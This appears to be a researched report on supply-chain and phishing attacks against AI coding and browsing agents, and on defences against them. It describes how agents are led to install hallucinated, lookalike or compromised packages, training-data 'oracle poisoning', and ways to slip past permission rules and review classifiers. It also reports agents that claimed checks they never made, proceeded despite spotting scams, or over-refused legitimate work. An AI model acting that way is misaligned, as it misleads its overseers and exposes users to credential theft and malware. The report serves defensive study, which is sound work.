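Some reports call an attack slopsquatting because the package names look machine-made. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes a burst of packages in August 2026 with names such as checkout-mobile-bnpl. It calls the names either AI slopsquatting or random, and does not indicate that anyone checked whether models produce them. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* covers the same campaign and gives a simpler explanation, that a program combined recurring words like "bigops" and "bnpl" with others.

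The package from this campaign that OpenSourceMalware examined had no install script and ran its malicious code when a program loaded it, so the default that npm had introduced a month earlier would not have stopped the attack.

One story fits the definition of slopsquatting. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, writes that a coding agent at the software company Softjourn recommended a package whose name the model had invented and an attacker had already registered. The engineer looked up the source code, saw a repository a few days old with almost no downloads, and didn't install the package. This account is second-hand, and an outsider can't tell whether the model invented the name or found the attacker's package through a search.

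### Correct names and compromised packages

Some of the attacks with the widest potential reach work even when the name is correct. In July 2025, an attacker sent a phishing email to a maintainer of eslint-config-prettier, a package that projects use to keep two code-checking tools from conflicting. SafeDep's *eslint-config-prettier Compromised* reports that the attacker gained the ability to publish the maintainer's packages and released at least four malicious versions of this one. The package had about 31 million downloads a week across all versions, more than 100,000 times as many as unused-imports. Most of those downloads would have been of safe versions.

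An agent that installed one of the malicious versions used the right package name and registry, and the version came from the right publishing account. The package was years old and extremely popular. Every check described earlier would have counted in the package's favour. Phishing emails often rely on lookalike domains, so such an attack may involve a deceptive name, but that name deceives the maintainer, not the people who install the package.

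The ChainDrop worm, malware that spreads from one package to others, is similarly hard to spot. An infected package that Unit 42 examined still had all its expected code and documentation. The worm had added two files to the package and a single line to its settings that ran one of those files before installation. npm 12 would block that line by default if the package were installed as a dependency.

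The checks an agent can make on a name would have given these results:

| Name | Does it exist? | Distance from the intended name | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| unused-imports | yes | 14 edits | A dependency on a private web server |
| @solana-launchpad/sdk | yes | no other name intended | The code of a dependency |
| Mann1988/awesome-claude-skills | yes | same project name, different owner | The owner, and a ZIP file in place of source code |
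| eslint-config-prettier | yes | 0 edits | The code of particular versions |

All four pass the existence check, and an edit-distance limit of one or two flags none of them. Checking the owner against a trusted source would have caught the third. Only examining what the package contains or does can catch the second and fourth.

Attackers may start to use genuine packages more often. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to the poisoning of trusted packages. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in npm's publishing system that exposed more than 1,500 packages, though this is not itself a recorded attack.

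### Harm traced to agents

None of these reports documents a theft or financial loss caused by an agent using a hallucinated or lookalike name. In the closest case, PromptMink, two agents apparently used a malicious package, but its name was neither hallucinated nor a lookalike, and no loss has been reported. Phishing sites did appear on domains that Unit 42's models had predicted, but no victim is known to have reached them through an AI assistant. The clearest evidence that agents install packages under unclaimed names still comes from researchers' harmless tests.

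There have probably been victims who went unrecorded, because this kind of harm is hard to trace. When a registry removes a malicious package, it knows how often the files were downloaded but usually not whether an agent or a person requested them. A project's history shows when a package was added but seldom why. If a stolen key is misused weeks later, the company may never connect it with an installation. Churilov found malware under only one hallucinated name, and there is no published record of who installed it.

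## Experiments on training and constraining models

Attackers have so far registered few of the package names that models hallucinate, so developers still have time to reduce these hallucinations. Some researchers restrict what a model can write, some retrain it, and others add a second program that checks its answers. Most of their tests count only the bad names that remain. That isn't enough to judge a method, because a model that never recommended a package, or a filter that rejected every link, would get a perfect score.

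### Allowing only listed names

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a program that prevents a model from writing an unlisted package name in an install command. It works while the model is writing:

1. A parser follows the text as it appears and separates prose from code. It does nothing until a line of code begins with `pip install`.
2. The program then compares the part of the package name written so far with a list of the 706,618 names on PyPI.
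3. Before each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program sets the score to minus infinity for any token that would produce a string with which no listed name begins. This reduces the token's probability to zero.
4. The model can end the name only where the text so far is a complete listed name. The program treats any further names on the line in the same way.

For example, after `pip install tabula`, the model can stop or complete the name as `tabula-py` or `tabulate`, but it can't generate a name that no package has.

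The program stores the list as a network of characters in which every complete path spells a listed name. Building the network takes 4.4 seconds, so the program builds it once and then loads a saved copy in less than a tenth of a second. Answers took 7% to 28% longer. Liu and colleagues report a delay of 0.05 to 0.3 seconds, but their measurements show 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama.

The PackMonitor experiments covered five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks that another model had designed to provoke hallucinations. The models hallucinated 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages they recommended without PackMonitor, and none with it. The zero confirms that the program works, but it was bound to occur because PackMonitor restricts names to the same list that was used to check for hallucinations.

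The test provides less evidence about whether the recommendations stay useful. Four of the models recommended 2% to 11% fewer packages with PackMonitor, and CodeLlama recommended 51% more. Liu and colleagues regard these totals as comparable, but they didn't test whether the packages suited the tasks. They also found no change in the models' scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Solving those problems means writing a single function, with no install command, so PackMonitor would hardly ever have intervened.

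A listed name can still be the wrong one. Suppose a model is about to write an unregistered name that begins with "tabula". Without PackMonitor, the install fails, and the agent or the user finds out. With PackMonitor, the model can only write a listed name. If it writes "tabula", the install succeeds and the user gets the wrong package with no error to reveal the mistake.

A listed name can also be malicious, because an attacker's package enters the list the next time the developer refreshes it. Refreshing less often keeps new malicious packages out for longer but also blocks legitimate new ones. PackMonitor accepts custom lists, so a company could supply a list of only the packages it has approved, which would make the guarantee much more useful.

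The tests covered only `pip install` commands in chat answers. A coding agent that writes a name into requirements.txt, which lists a Python project's dependencies, would bypass the parser. The method also requires access to the model's token scores, which developers have with open models but rarely with commercial ones.

### Training invented names away

Retraining changes the model itself, so it can work wherever the model writes a name. The simplest form is fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, in this case answers that contain only real packages. Spracklen and colleagues (2024) used it to reduce DeepSeek-Coder's hallucination rate from 16.1% to 2.7% and CodeLlama's from 26.3% to 10.3%. But fine-tuning also made both models much worse at coding. According to the comparison by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's from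 18.3% to 4.3%.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to avoid this damage with a method they call adaptive unlearning. It trains the model on its own answers and treats package names differently from the surrounding text:

1. The model answers programming questions, and a program looks up each package name in a saved copy of PyPI's index.
2. The program sorts the tokens into those of names it found, those of names it didn't find, and all others.
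3. Training makes the names it found more likely and the missing names less likely, and keeps the other tokens close to their original probabilities.
4. When a question stops producing hallucinated names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process starts again.

The training minimises this sum:

loss = L(real names) + 1.25 × L(hallucinated names) + L(other tokens)

The first and third terms fall as the model gives those tokens a higher probability. The middle term is −log σ(−β log(p/p₀)), where p is the current probability of a hallucinated name, p₀ is its probability in the original model, β sets the strength, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This term falls as p drops below p₀, then levels off. An older method, gradient ascent, pushes p down without such a limit, which can ruin a model's other abilities.

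Spracklen and colleagues tried both methods on two DeepSeek-Coder models:

| | Hallucination rate, 7B model | Coding score, 7B model | Hallucination rate, 16B model | Coding score, 16B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.2% | 67.0% | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% | 13.8% | 77.4% |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% | 6.1% | 73.2% |

Adaptive unlearning removed more hallucinations than gradient ascent, but it lowered the larger model's coding ability by four points, while gradient ascent didn't lower it. The researchers suspect the drop occurred because the larger model uses only part of its network for each token, but they didn't test this.

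All 40 test questions were rewordings of the 20 training questions. The results therefore show that the effect survives a change of wording, which a user would introduce, but not that the model invents fewer names for tasks it never trained on. Without rewordings during training, the hallucination rate stayed above 10%. It fell to 3.9% with six rewordings per question, but rose to 6.3% with ten.

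The hallucination rate also doesn't measure whether the remaining names are the right ones. In one of the paper's examples, a question about building a Python web framework, training suppressed two invented names and made uvicorn and wsgiref almost certain. wsgiref comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it, but it counted as correct because PyPI has an entry under that name.

A separate group, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), tested transfer more directly in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. Their method, BOUND, finds the parts of a model that most affect its preference for hallucinated names over real ones. It then trains small additions to those parts, averaging 731 kilobytes, and leaves the original model unchanged.

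Across three open models, BOUND cut the hallucination rate on requests for package recommendations by 79.9% for the questions used for the edit and by 65.4% for new ones. The reduction shrank to 34.0% when the models had to give install commands, and to 12.8% when they had to write code. A 12.8% reduction would lower a hallucination rate of 20% only to 17.4%. Coding agents mostly write code and commands, so the two smaller figures are a better guide to how much BOUND would help them.

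### Attackers who register a name first

Adaptive unlearning relies on PyPI to determine which package names are real. If an attacker registers a hallucinated name before the developer saves a copy of the index, the program treats the name as real and reinforces it, so the model learns to recommend the attacker's package more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning" and warn that nothing in the process would reveal it. The measured hallucination rate would even fall, because the name would no longer count as hallucinated.

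An attacker would only need to prompt the model and register the names it invents most often. The few registrations in Churilov's study suggest that this is still rare, but a developer who regularly retrained a model against the live registry would give attackers a new opportunity each time.

Spracklen and colleagues recommend auditing the copy of the index for such registrations. A developer can't examine hundreds of thousands of packages but could examine those the model recommends, starting with the newest. The developer could instead use an index saved before the model's release, when no attacker could yet have collected its answers, but training would then suppress legitimate packages published since.

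BOUND and PackMonitor also treat any package that exists as valid, so they have the same weakness. PackMonitor's developer can correct a mistake by deleting one name from its list, whereas a preference that a model learned in training takes more training to remove.

### Seven defences on the same questions

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. One, the retrieval of package information described earlier, lowered hallucination rates except in JavaScript. In another, self-refinement, the model criticises and revises its own answer up to five times.

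The other five change how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Contrastive decoding favours tokens that are more probable under a stronger model than under a weaker one. DoLa makes a similar comparison between the late and early layers of a single model, and ALCD makes it only where the model is uncertain. Nudging takes the next token from a second model when no token is clearly the most probable under the first.

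The table averages the published hallucination rates over eight small models and four programming languages. For the last column, the user told the model to install and use a package that doesn't exist.

| Defence | Ordinary questions | User names a nonexistent package |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 59.3% |
| Self-refinement | 25.6% | 59.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 74.7% |
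| Nudging | 26.5% | 73.8% |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 74.8% |
| ALCD | 33.8% | 81.1% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 84.9% |

The averages hide large differences between models. On ordinary questions, nudging lowered the rate from 29.3% to 17.1% for the six models from other companies, about as much as retrieval did. For the two DeepSeek models, it raised the rate from 30.9% to 54.9%. Developers therefore need to test a defence on the model that will use it.

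None of the five token-picking methods helped when the user supplied the false name. Once the name is in the prompt, the model is likely to repeat it, and the token probabilities don't show whether the package exists. Retrieval adds outside evidence, and self-refinement has the model revise its answer, but both still left nearly 60% of package mentions hallucinated. The lowest rate in any single test was 11.4%, for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model using retrieval in Python.

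Djire and colleagues also scored how useful the recommendations were. They wrote each question from the description of a real package, so they could check whether a model recommended that package or ones with similar descriptions. The score combines precision (the share of recommendations that match) with recall (the share of matching packages that the model recommended). If only one package matches and a model recommends it along with three others, precision is 25%, recall is 100% and the combined score is 40%. The other three may be sensible alternatives, so the score is better for comparing defences than for judging any one answer.

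Greedy decoding had the highest usefulness score under all five versions of the reference list, followed by self-refinement and nudging. This ranking omits retrieval, the defence with the fewest hallucinations, so it doesn't show whether retrieval also gives useful recommendations.

Djire and colleagues recommend nudging as the best compromise among the token-picking methods. However, nudging cut the number of Python packages in the models' output from about 80,000 to 17,600, and 29% of the Rust programs that the larger DeepSeek model generated with it contained syntax errors. In the PackMonitor tests, retrieval combined with self-refinement cut CodeLlama's hallucination rate from 6.3% to 1.3%, but it also cut the number of packages the model recommended from 1,004 to 231.

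### A detector with two layers

Raj and Sahu check a model's answers with a separate program. Its first layer looks up each package name on PyPI and flags those without an entry. The second applies a random forest, which combines the results of 400 decision trees, to the names that do exist. The forest uses ten features. Eight are properties of the name, such as its length, its distance from popular names and whether it contains words like "super" or "magic". The other two, from PyPI, are the number of maintainers and whether the entry links to GitHub.

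If the program flags a name, the model tries again at a higher temperature, and after a second failure a larger model takes over. Raj and Sahu tested this on 300 Python requests, about a third of them written to provoke hallucinations. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced 186 answers without a flagged name on the first attempt and 28 more on the second. The larger Llama model produced such answers in 14 of the 85 cases passed to it, bringing the total to 228 (76%).

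The two models often invented the same names, so Raj and Sahu suggest using a backup model from a different company. That may help less than they hope, because the two Anthropic models in Churilov's study shared fewer invented names than the average pair of models.

The detector raised 179 flags, 90 of them for names that were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that an existence check alone would miss half of the hallucinations. But their count includes repeated flags for the same name, and 36 of the 90 were for pil. Another 18 were for faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage. All six names are wrong in an install command but correct in an import statement, and the detector takes names from both. Up to 54 of the 90 flags may therefore be false alarms about correct code.

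The program has a table of import names that should prevent this mistake, but it checks the table only when PyPI has no entry for a name. Raj and Sahu chose this order for security. If the program checked the table first, an attacker who registered cv2 could have that package accepted as opencv-python. But this order also leaves correct uses of PIL unprotected, because PyPI has an entry for pil. Checking import statements and install commands separately would resolve the conflict, since only the install command fetches anything.

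Raj and Sahu haven't audited the flagged packages and don't report that any is malicious. At least one of the others, taskgraph, is a Mozilla project.

They also found that the 400 trees were unnecessary. A one-line rule that flags any package with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link scored 0.99 on average, against 0.98 for the trees, where 1 is perfect. However, each of the seven test sets contained only 2 to 12 hallucinated names. PyPI's public interface rarely shows maintainers, so the rule mostly checks whether the publisher entered a GitHub link, which an attacker can do in seconds. The detector may also rate legitimate new packages as suspicious for months.

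Hillah and colleagues designed their detector to give a probability instead of a verdict, so that developers can set how high it must be before the detector interrupts their work. On ordinary programming questions, their six models hallucinated almost no packages once the researchers had accounted for import names. Nearly every alarm during such work would therefore be false, so the threshold matters a great deal.

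### A filter trained on 280 addresses

Filters for web addresses have had less testing. *MalURLBench* introduces one called URLGuard, which judges a link before the browsing agent opens it. URLGuard is a version of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 140 malicious and 140 normal addresses, each with a reason for its label.

The malicious training addresses all imitated links for online shopping, and the researchers tested URLGuard on the benchmark's other nine situations. The acceptance rates were:

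| Situation | Llama 2 before training | URLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel tracking | 96% | 0% |
| Customer service | 99% | 0% |
| News | 94% | 0% |
| Short videos | 99% | 0% |
| Job search | 98% | 1% |
| Food delivery | 94% | 5% |
| Concerts | 100% | 14% |
| Music | 100% | 61% |
| Weather | 100% | 70% |

Average acceptance fell from 98% to 17%. The researchers attribute the high rates for music and weather to the small training set. They take the overall improvement as proof that models lack knowledge of malicious addresses, but the 280 training examples may just have taught this model to reject more links.

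The benchmark has no legitimate links that could settle the question, and the researchers report no false alarm rate. If one link in 1,000 were bad and URLGuard wrongly rejected only 5% of legitimate links, fewer than 2% of its rejections would be correct. A better test would include genuine links with the same reassuring phrases as the fake ones, since real companies also use words like "official" in their addresses.

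URLGuard did transfer to new situations, but the links there used the same tricks as in training, and none had a lookalike domain.

### Teaching agents to check first

None of these methods teaches an agent to verify a name before acting, which many agents fail to do. 1Password reports that models almost always recognise a dangerous email when asked about it but may still act on one during a task. Bagmar and Saraf found that models that had installed a planted package likewise recognised the problem when asked about it.

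Written guidance can close much of this gap. When 1Password gave each model in its workplace test a 1,200-word agent skill, critical failures, such as leaked passwords, fell from 65 to 2. The skill, *security-awareness*, covers phishing and checking domains, and requires the agent to analyse a request before complying with it. According to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, the weaker models came much closer to the stronger ones, and several models had no critical failures in repeated runs.

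1Password wrote both the skill and the test, so results on someone else's scenarios would be more convincing. Advice to be careful can also stop legitimate work, as it did with Claude Sonnet 5 in the login tests by Ahmed and colleagues.

Training could lead agents to make such checks regardless of what is in the prompt. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, seems suited to this, but no published study appears to have used it to train agents to verify package or domain names. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Phishing Detection with Transformer-Based Semantic Features* (2025) describes what it calls an agent, but this is a classifier that labels web addresses and doesn't browse or log in to anything.

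Choosing a reward would be difficult. Rewarding an agent for choosing any package that exists would repeat the weakness of adaptive unlearning, because an attacker's package exists too. An agent rewarded only for avoiding traps could do well by refusing everything. The reward also could not rely on the agent's own account, since one agent that Bagmar and Saraf tested described checks it had never made. A sounder reward would be based on recorded lookups and installs, and the training would have to include enough genuine tasks that needless refusals lowered the agent's reward.

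## What a safe agent does

Until training makes agents check names reliably, their instructions and the software around them have to ensure that they do. Agents need to check names most carefully when they fetch code or send something to a website.

### Installing a package

This procedure applies whenever an agent is about to fetch software by name, whether through an install command, npx or a project file it has just edited.

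1. Use what the project already pins. Most package managers can keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package and usually a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Someone has already chosen these packages, so reinstalling them introduces no new name. The agent should first check whether one of them can do the job. Any name that the agent itself added to the project's files during the task counts as new.

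2. Trace a new name to the project's own site or repository. The agent should find the project first and take the package name from its instructions, because models recall names unreliably. The registry entry's link to a repository isn't enough, since the publisher wrote it. The repository has to name the package in return. For an npx command, the agent also has to find out which package contains that command.

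3. Compare the publisher, age and purpose in the registry entry with those of the project. The purpose exposes tabula, a table formatter that the agent wanted for PDF files. The publisher exposes copies, and also honest mistakes like the one in Clerk's documentation, where the name belonged to nobody at Clerk. A registration date from last week is suspicious for a tool that has supposedly existed for years, but normal for a new one.

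4. Install one exact version in a sandbox, with install scripts off. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. The npm command is `npm install --save-exact --ignore-scripts <name>@<version>`. Without `--save-exact`, npm writes a version range into package.json that also permits later minor releases. In Python, `pip install --only-binary :all: <name>==<version>` refuses packages that pip would have to build from source, a process that can run the author's code. The sandbox should hold no access keys, because the package's ordinary code will still run when the agent tests its work.

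5. Record the choice. One or two sentences in the commit message can give the version, the publisher, the page where the agent found the name and the reason for preferring this package. In the PromptMink case, the project's history listed Claude as co-author but didn't show who had picked the malicious package. The record should link to lookups that the agent's software logged, since one agent in an earlier test described checks it had never made.

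If the registry has no package under the name, the agent should go back to the project's own instructions rather than try similar names. An agent that guesses until something installs will stop at the first name anybody has registered, and an attacker may have registered it to catch such guesses. The missing name may be a correct import that needs no installation, like `@ember/service`, or a package that exists only in the company's private registry. In the second case, the agent should check that registry and never switch to the public one. If the name is a mistake in someone's documentation, the agent should tell the user even if it finds another way to finish the task, because an attacker could still register the name.

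### Logging in, paying or uploading

Reading an unfamiliar page is usually low-risk, although the page may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. The following steps matter before the agent submits anything or runs a downloaded file.

1. Isolate the registrable domain with software that uses the Public Suffix List. A model that reads the address by eye can mistake a familiar subdomain or path for the owner's name.

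2. Decode any Punycode, and keep both forms. The readable form shows which word the domain resembles and which alphabets it mixes. The encoded form is the one to compare with a saved domain, because two names that look identical on screen differ there.

3. Reach important sites, such as banks and email accounts, from a saved address. This can be a bookmark or an entry in a password manager. An address in the user's request is the next best source, but the user may have copied it from a phishing message. If it conflicts with the saved one, the agent should ask. If the user has neither, a bill or contract is a better source than a link in an email, and the agent should have the user confirm the domain before the first login.

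4. Check the domain again just before submitting, because the page may have redirected the browser or the form may send its contents elsewhere. The agent should give no password, payment or file to a domain that isn't tied to the task. The organisation's saved domain is tied to it. So is another domain to which the organisation's own page sends customers, as when a shop passes buyers to a payment company. A link in an email creates no such tie.

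An agent that notices a mismatch should not be able to submit anything until it has resolved the mismatch using a saved address or the user's answer. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents often mentioned a specific problem with a scam site and then went ahead anyway. Software can enforce this block more reliably than a reminder to be careful.

### When to proceed, ask or stop

The agent's decision should depend on how suspicious the name looks, how much damage a wrong name could do, and whether anyone could undo that damage.

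| Action | Result if the name is wrong | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Read a registry entry or web page | Wasted time or false information | Proceed |
| Install from an unchanged lockfile | Little new risk | Proceed |
| Try a checked package in a sandbox without keys | The user deletes the sandbox | Proceed and record it |
| Add a new package to code that others run | Malware spreads to colleagues and customers | Ask, unless the company has approved the package |
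| Run a new package on a machine with access keys | Thieves have the keys within seconds | Ask, and offer the sandbox |
| Log in where no saved address exists | An attacker may empty the account before the user changes the password | Ask |
| Enter a password on a domain that imitates a saved one | The same | Stop, and offer the saved address |
| Install a package that a security database lists as malicious | The attacker's code runs | Stop |

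Asking the user is useful only if they know something the agent can't look up. Users can say which tool they meant or whether their bank has changed its address, but they can rarely judge a package's publisher better than an agent that has just read the registry entry. Most alarms about names are false, so a user who is asked about each one will soon approve them all. The agent should stop, without offering a choice, when approval wouldn't make the action any safer.

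OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar scale. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional reviewer, a second agent that lets low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed if policy allows them, requires enough authorisation from the user for high-risk actions, and denies critical ones. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an equivalent. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. For packages, that would mean a "yes" covers one name at one version.

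A good message about a package might read as follows, with the version number filled in:

> I haven't installed anything yet. You asked for tabula to extract tables from PDF files, but the tabula package on PyPI formats plain-text tables and was last updated in 2012. The PDF project's own instructions use tabula-py. Should I install tabula-py [version] in the sandbox?

And for a login page:

> I stopped before entering your password because the link in the email opens northbank-login.example, which is a different domain from your saved address for the bank, northbank.example. I can open the saved address and look for the bank's message there. If you think the bank has moved, I suggest calling the number on your card before using the new site.

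Both messages begin with what the agent has and hasn't done, and give the exact names so the user can compare them. They also offer a safe way to finish the task, so a user who answers "yes" without reading closely gets tabula-py or the bank's real site.

### Fixing versions and sources

A model can skip any step in these procedures, so package managers and sandboxes should enforce as many of them as possible.

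pip's *Secure installs* warns that pip, Python's standard package manager, makes no checks against remote tampering by default. With `--require-hashes`, it installs a file only if the file matches a hash in the project's requirements.txt. Every package and every dependency then needs an exact version and a hash, because an attacker could use a single unhashed one to slip in bad code. A hash that PyPI supplies with the download doesn't count, since anyone who could alter the file there might alter the hash too.

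A matching hash proves that the file is the one somebody recorded earlier, but not that they recorded the right package. pip displays the hashes of the files it has fetched, which makes it easy to start a list, but an agent that copies them after choosing an impostor locks the project to the impostor. Hashes therefore protect the result of the checks in steps 2 and 3 but can't replace those checks.

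A company can go further by restricting agents to a private registry of approved packages. A hallucinated name then normally matches no package. This protection fails if the package manager also checks a public registry, as in dependency confusion. *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, a guide for the package manager pnpm, describes a setting that records each package's registry in the lockfile, so another registry can't substitute a package with the same name and version. npm's *Config* advises companies to own their private scope (the prefix that begins with @) on the public registry too.

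npm 12 also restricts where dependencies come from. By default it refuses packages that it would have to fetch from a Git repository or from most web addresses outside the registry. The second rule would have stopped unused-imports from bringing in its second package, which came from a private web server. The first closes a less obvious gap. GitHub explains that a Git dependency's settings file could replace the Git program itself and so run code even with install scripts off.

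When a developer approves a package's install scripts, npm by default approves only that version, so a hijacked later release needs a new approval. This does little to protect the developer if the agent can grant the approval itself or use the setting that lets all scripts run. A company can forbid those commands in the agent's settings, but a ban may match only one way of writing a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode config* gives the example of a rule for `git push` that misses `git -C <dir> push`. If the limit has to hold, it recommends using a program that inspects the whole command.

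Even if an agent blocks install scripts and unusual sources, code can still run in other ways. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes configuration files for seven tools, including VS Code, Cursor and Claude Code, that can contain a shell command. Some tools run the command when a developer opens the folder or starts an agent session, usually after one prompt asking whether to trust the folder. An agent should therefore inspect an unfamiliar repository in a sandbox, even if it installs nothing.

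### Waiting before a new release

Package managers can refuse versions that are only hours or days old. In *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, mcollina argues that this helps because registries remove most malicious versions within hours. According to pnpm, security companies find most of these versions, so the delay can work even if every ordinary user waits.

The settings are easy to get wrong because their units differ. A value of 7 means seven days in npm, but seven minutes in pnpm and in Yarn, another package manager. The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* gives its developers a three-day setting for Yarn. pip and the Python tool uv can exclude packages uploaded after a chosen date. MLflow's *Secure installs* recommends using the date of the last audit rather than a rolling period such as "7 days", because the latter gives different results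 over time.

A waiting period works best against hijacked releases of popular packages, such as eslint-config-prettier, because scanners and maintainers notice these releases quickly. It works less well against slopsquatting, because an attacker can let a package age before using it in an attack, and a rarely used package may go unnoticed for much longer than a day.

### Limiting what code can reach

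If the agent installs malware, a network limit can prevent the malware from sending anything out. Codex can restrict its commands to a list of approved hosts. An exact entry matches only that host, so it excludes lookalike domains without measuring how similar they are. The operating system should apply the limit to every program the agent starts. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's sandbox restrictions cover tools such as npm as well as the agent's own file tools.

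An approved list can still be too broad. Including a public registry permits every package there, and including github.com permits every public repository and may give malware somewhere to upload stolen data. OpenAI also warns that its check for domains that resolve to private addresses reduces the risk from hostile domain records but doesn't remove it.

Keeping secrets away from installed code limits the damage further. The cloud version of Codex installs packages in a setup phase, then deletes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network before the agent starts work. This protects against the agent's later mistakes, but a malicious package could still run during setup, while both the secrets and the network are available. Willison's *268 posts tagged “coding-agents”* describes another design, from November 2026. The agent's code runs in a separate sandbox and a proxy adds the access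 key to approved requests, so the code can use the service without holding the key.

### Credentials tied to a domain

For logins, the strongest control is a credential that doesn't work on the wrong site. A passkey replaces the password with two linked cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the private one. At each login, the site sends a fresh challenge, and the device signs it only if the browser is on the domain the user created the passkey for. A page at northbank-login.example can't obtain a signature that northbank.example would accept, even if the agent believes the page is real.

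A password manager offers weaker protection, because an agent that can read the password can still submit it to a lookalike site, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 1Password's workplace test. A safer vault would check the domain and then fill in the form itself, without showing the password to the model. If the domain doesn't match, the vault should refuse, and only the user should be able to override it.

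Many sites keep a password as a backup for the passkey, so a phishing page can ask for the password instead. An agent that sees a password form where the user normally signs in with a passkey should treat it as a reason to stop. Neither control protects a card number typed into a fake shop or a file uploaded to one, so the agent still has to check the domain.

### What products do by default

Package managers have become stricter at different speeds. pnpm began blocking install scripts in January 2025 and added a 24-hour wait before installing new releases in April 2026, according to release dates collected by blog.stephane-robert.info. npm blocked the scripts in July 2026, but its waiting period is off by default. pip still builds and runs code from source packages unless the user forbids it.

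The two coding agents with the most detailed public rules handle new names differently. The Codex column reflects OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026.

| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with standard local settings |
|---|---|---|
| Packages already in the project's files | Allowed | Asks the user if the install needs the network |
| A package name that the agent chose | A second model decides | Asks the user if the install needs the network |
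| Network access for sandboxed commands | Off; a second model reviews the hosts that a command needs | Off; asks the user |
| Web search | Live pages are possible | OpenAI's stored copies of pages |

Interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode. A classifier, by default Claude Sonnet 5, reviews most actions in place of the user. It blocks commands that download code from the web and run it immediately. If the company has named an internal registry, the classifier also blocks installs that bypass it.

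*Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the March 2026 version of the rules, which gave agents automatic permission for a project's declared packages. That permission lapsed if the agent had edited the list of packages during the session. It also excluded package names that the agent had chosen, because of the risk of typosquatting. The classifier had to judge those names, but they weren't banned.

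The classifier may lack the information to do so. Claude Code leaves out the results of earlier tool calls when it sends the classifier an action to review, so that hostile text on a web page can't influence the verdict. This also removes whatever the agent learned from the registry. The classifier would have to judge `pip install tabula` from the conversation, the project's instructions and its own training, which is least reliable for new packages. Developers can use a small program called a hook to pass it extra facts, ideally including the package's publisher and purpose.

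Auto mode lets Anthropic's Chrome extension open addresses that the user named and internal domains that the company trusts. It blocks actions that could send credentials to an origin other than the page's own. That rule might not catch an ordinary phishing form, which sends the password to the same site that displays the form. Auto mode would also allow an address that the user pasted from a scam email, because the user named it.

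OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy for the company's own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This is stricter than Codex's basic on-off network setting requires.

### Judgement or fixed gates

Developers disagree about how far to rely on a model's judgement. Willison distrusts protections that use AI to detect attacks, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. He prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. He also points out that if a project hasn't pinned its package versions, automatically allowing its declared packages would let a compromised release install without review. Churchill wants a fixed gate that checks an agent's package against the registry and the lockfile. A person would have to review any package that is days old and has no history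 before it could be installed.

Human review is also unreliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The article also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence because nearly all the commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too.

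The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore lowered the rejection rate, but most testers approved the command even when fresh. Using the testers alongside the classifier would have helped very little, since they caught only six commands that it missed, and 110 got past both.

The testers were working in an artificial environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and Anthropic was testing its own product. More importantly for lookalike names, the commands were visibly dangerous. `npm install` followed by a plausible name looks harmless to both people and classifiers, so neither percentage measures how often a person or a classifier would catch a bad package.

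In OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the company's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task, such as by weakening security settings. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees.

Strict approval gates can make people less safe if they interrupt too often. Trębacz and colleagues found that users frustrated by approvals switch to full access, where the sandbox no longer restrains the agent, or permit every command that begins with "python". Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* predicts that developers will also loosen script approvals after a few builds fail because a dependency's script didn't run.

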